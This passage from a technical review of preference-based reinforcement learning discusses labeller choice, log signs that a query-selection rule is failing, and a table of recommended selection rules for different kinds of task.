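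The choice of labellers matters because the designers know which behaviour the reward is meant to encourage. *LEMUR* used its own authors as labellers in its human test, as did several of the studies of skipped and mismatched pairs. For six of their eight robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues used contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm, though with only one run per task. They told the contractors to judge only what they saw in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got into that situation, which is a useful model for instructions.

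### Signs that a rule is failing

Some problems show up in the logs long before the final return does:

- The teacher skips many more of the rule's questions than of random ones. On the hammer task, disagreement left a quarter as many usable labels as random choice. Weighting the score by the chance of an answer can help, but keeping only the clearest pairs did badly for Mu and colleagues.
- The batch contains near-duplicates. To check, retrain the reward models on half of a batch and predict the other half. If they were close to guessing before and now get nearly everything right, half of the questions would have been enough. Smaller batches or clustering should help.
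- The clips show behaviour that the policy no longer produces. The age of each clip is a quick indicator, and the probability that the current policy would take the same actions is a better one. The remedy is to draw the pool from recent trajectories.
- The agent performs one stage well and never starts the next. If it hovers beside a handle while the learned reward for hovering exceeds that for pulling, the labels probably don't link the two stages. A few dozen questions that compare clips across the boundary should show whether that is the cause.

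### A first choice for each kind of task

The table gives a starting point for the test. "Moderate" means the evidence comes from repeated runs on several tasks or many runs on one, nearly always with scripted teachers.

| Task | First choice | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking or running, about 100 labels | random pairs from the latest trajectories | Hu and colleagues: five runs per task, and a test that changed only the source of the clips | moderate |
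| Walking or running, 1,000 labels or more, reliable teacher | disagreement or entropy | Lee and colleagues: ten runs on one task; *LEMUR*: a small gain on another | moderate |
| Robot arm, task with distinct stages | stage distance combined with disagreement | Luan and colleagues: five runs per task, higher success than PEBBLE on every robot-arm task | moderate |
| Teacher who often skips or guesses | information gain times the chance of an answer | Wu and colleagues: five runs on one task with a simulated teacher | weak to moderate |
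| Reward made of a few known features | information gain, with a varied batch | Bıyık and colleagues: 100 simulated reward functions per task, and small studies with people | strong in simulation |
| Atari games from screen images | random pairs | Christiano and colleagues: three runs per game; Ibarz and colleagues: a remark without figures | weak |
| Good behaviour almost never appears in the pool | random pairs, with the effort going into demonstrations or exploration | Ibarz and colleagues: no progress from preferences alone on two games | moderate |
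| Fixed dataset of recorded behaviour | random pairs, after checking that the reward matters | Shin and colleagues: three runs per task, and an order that changes with the algorithm | weak |
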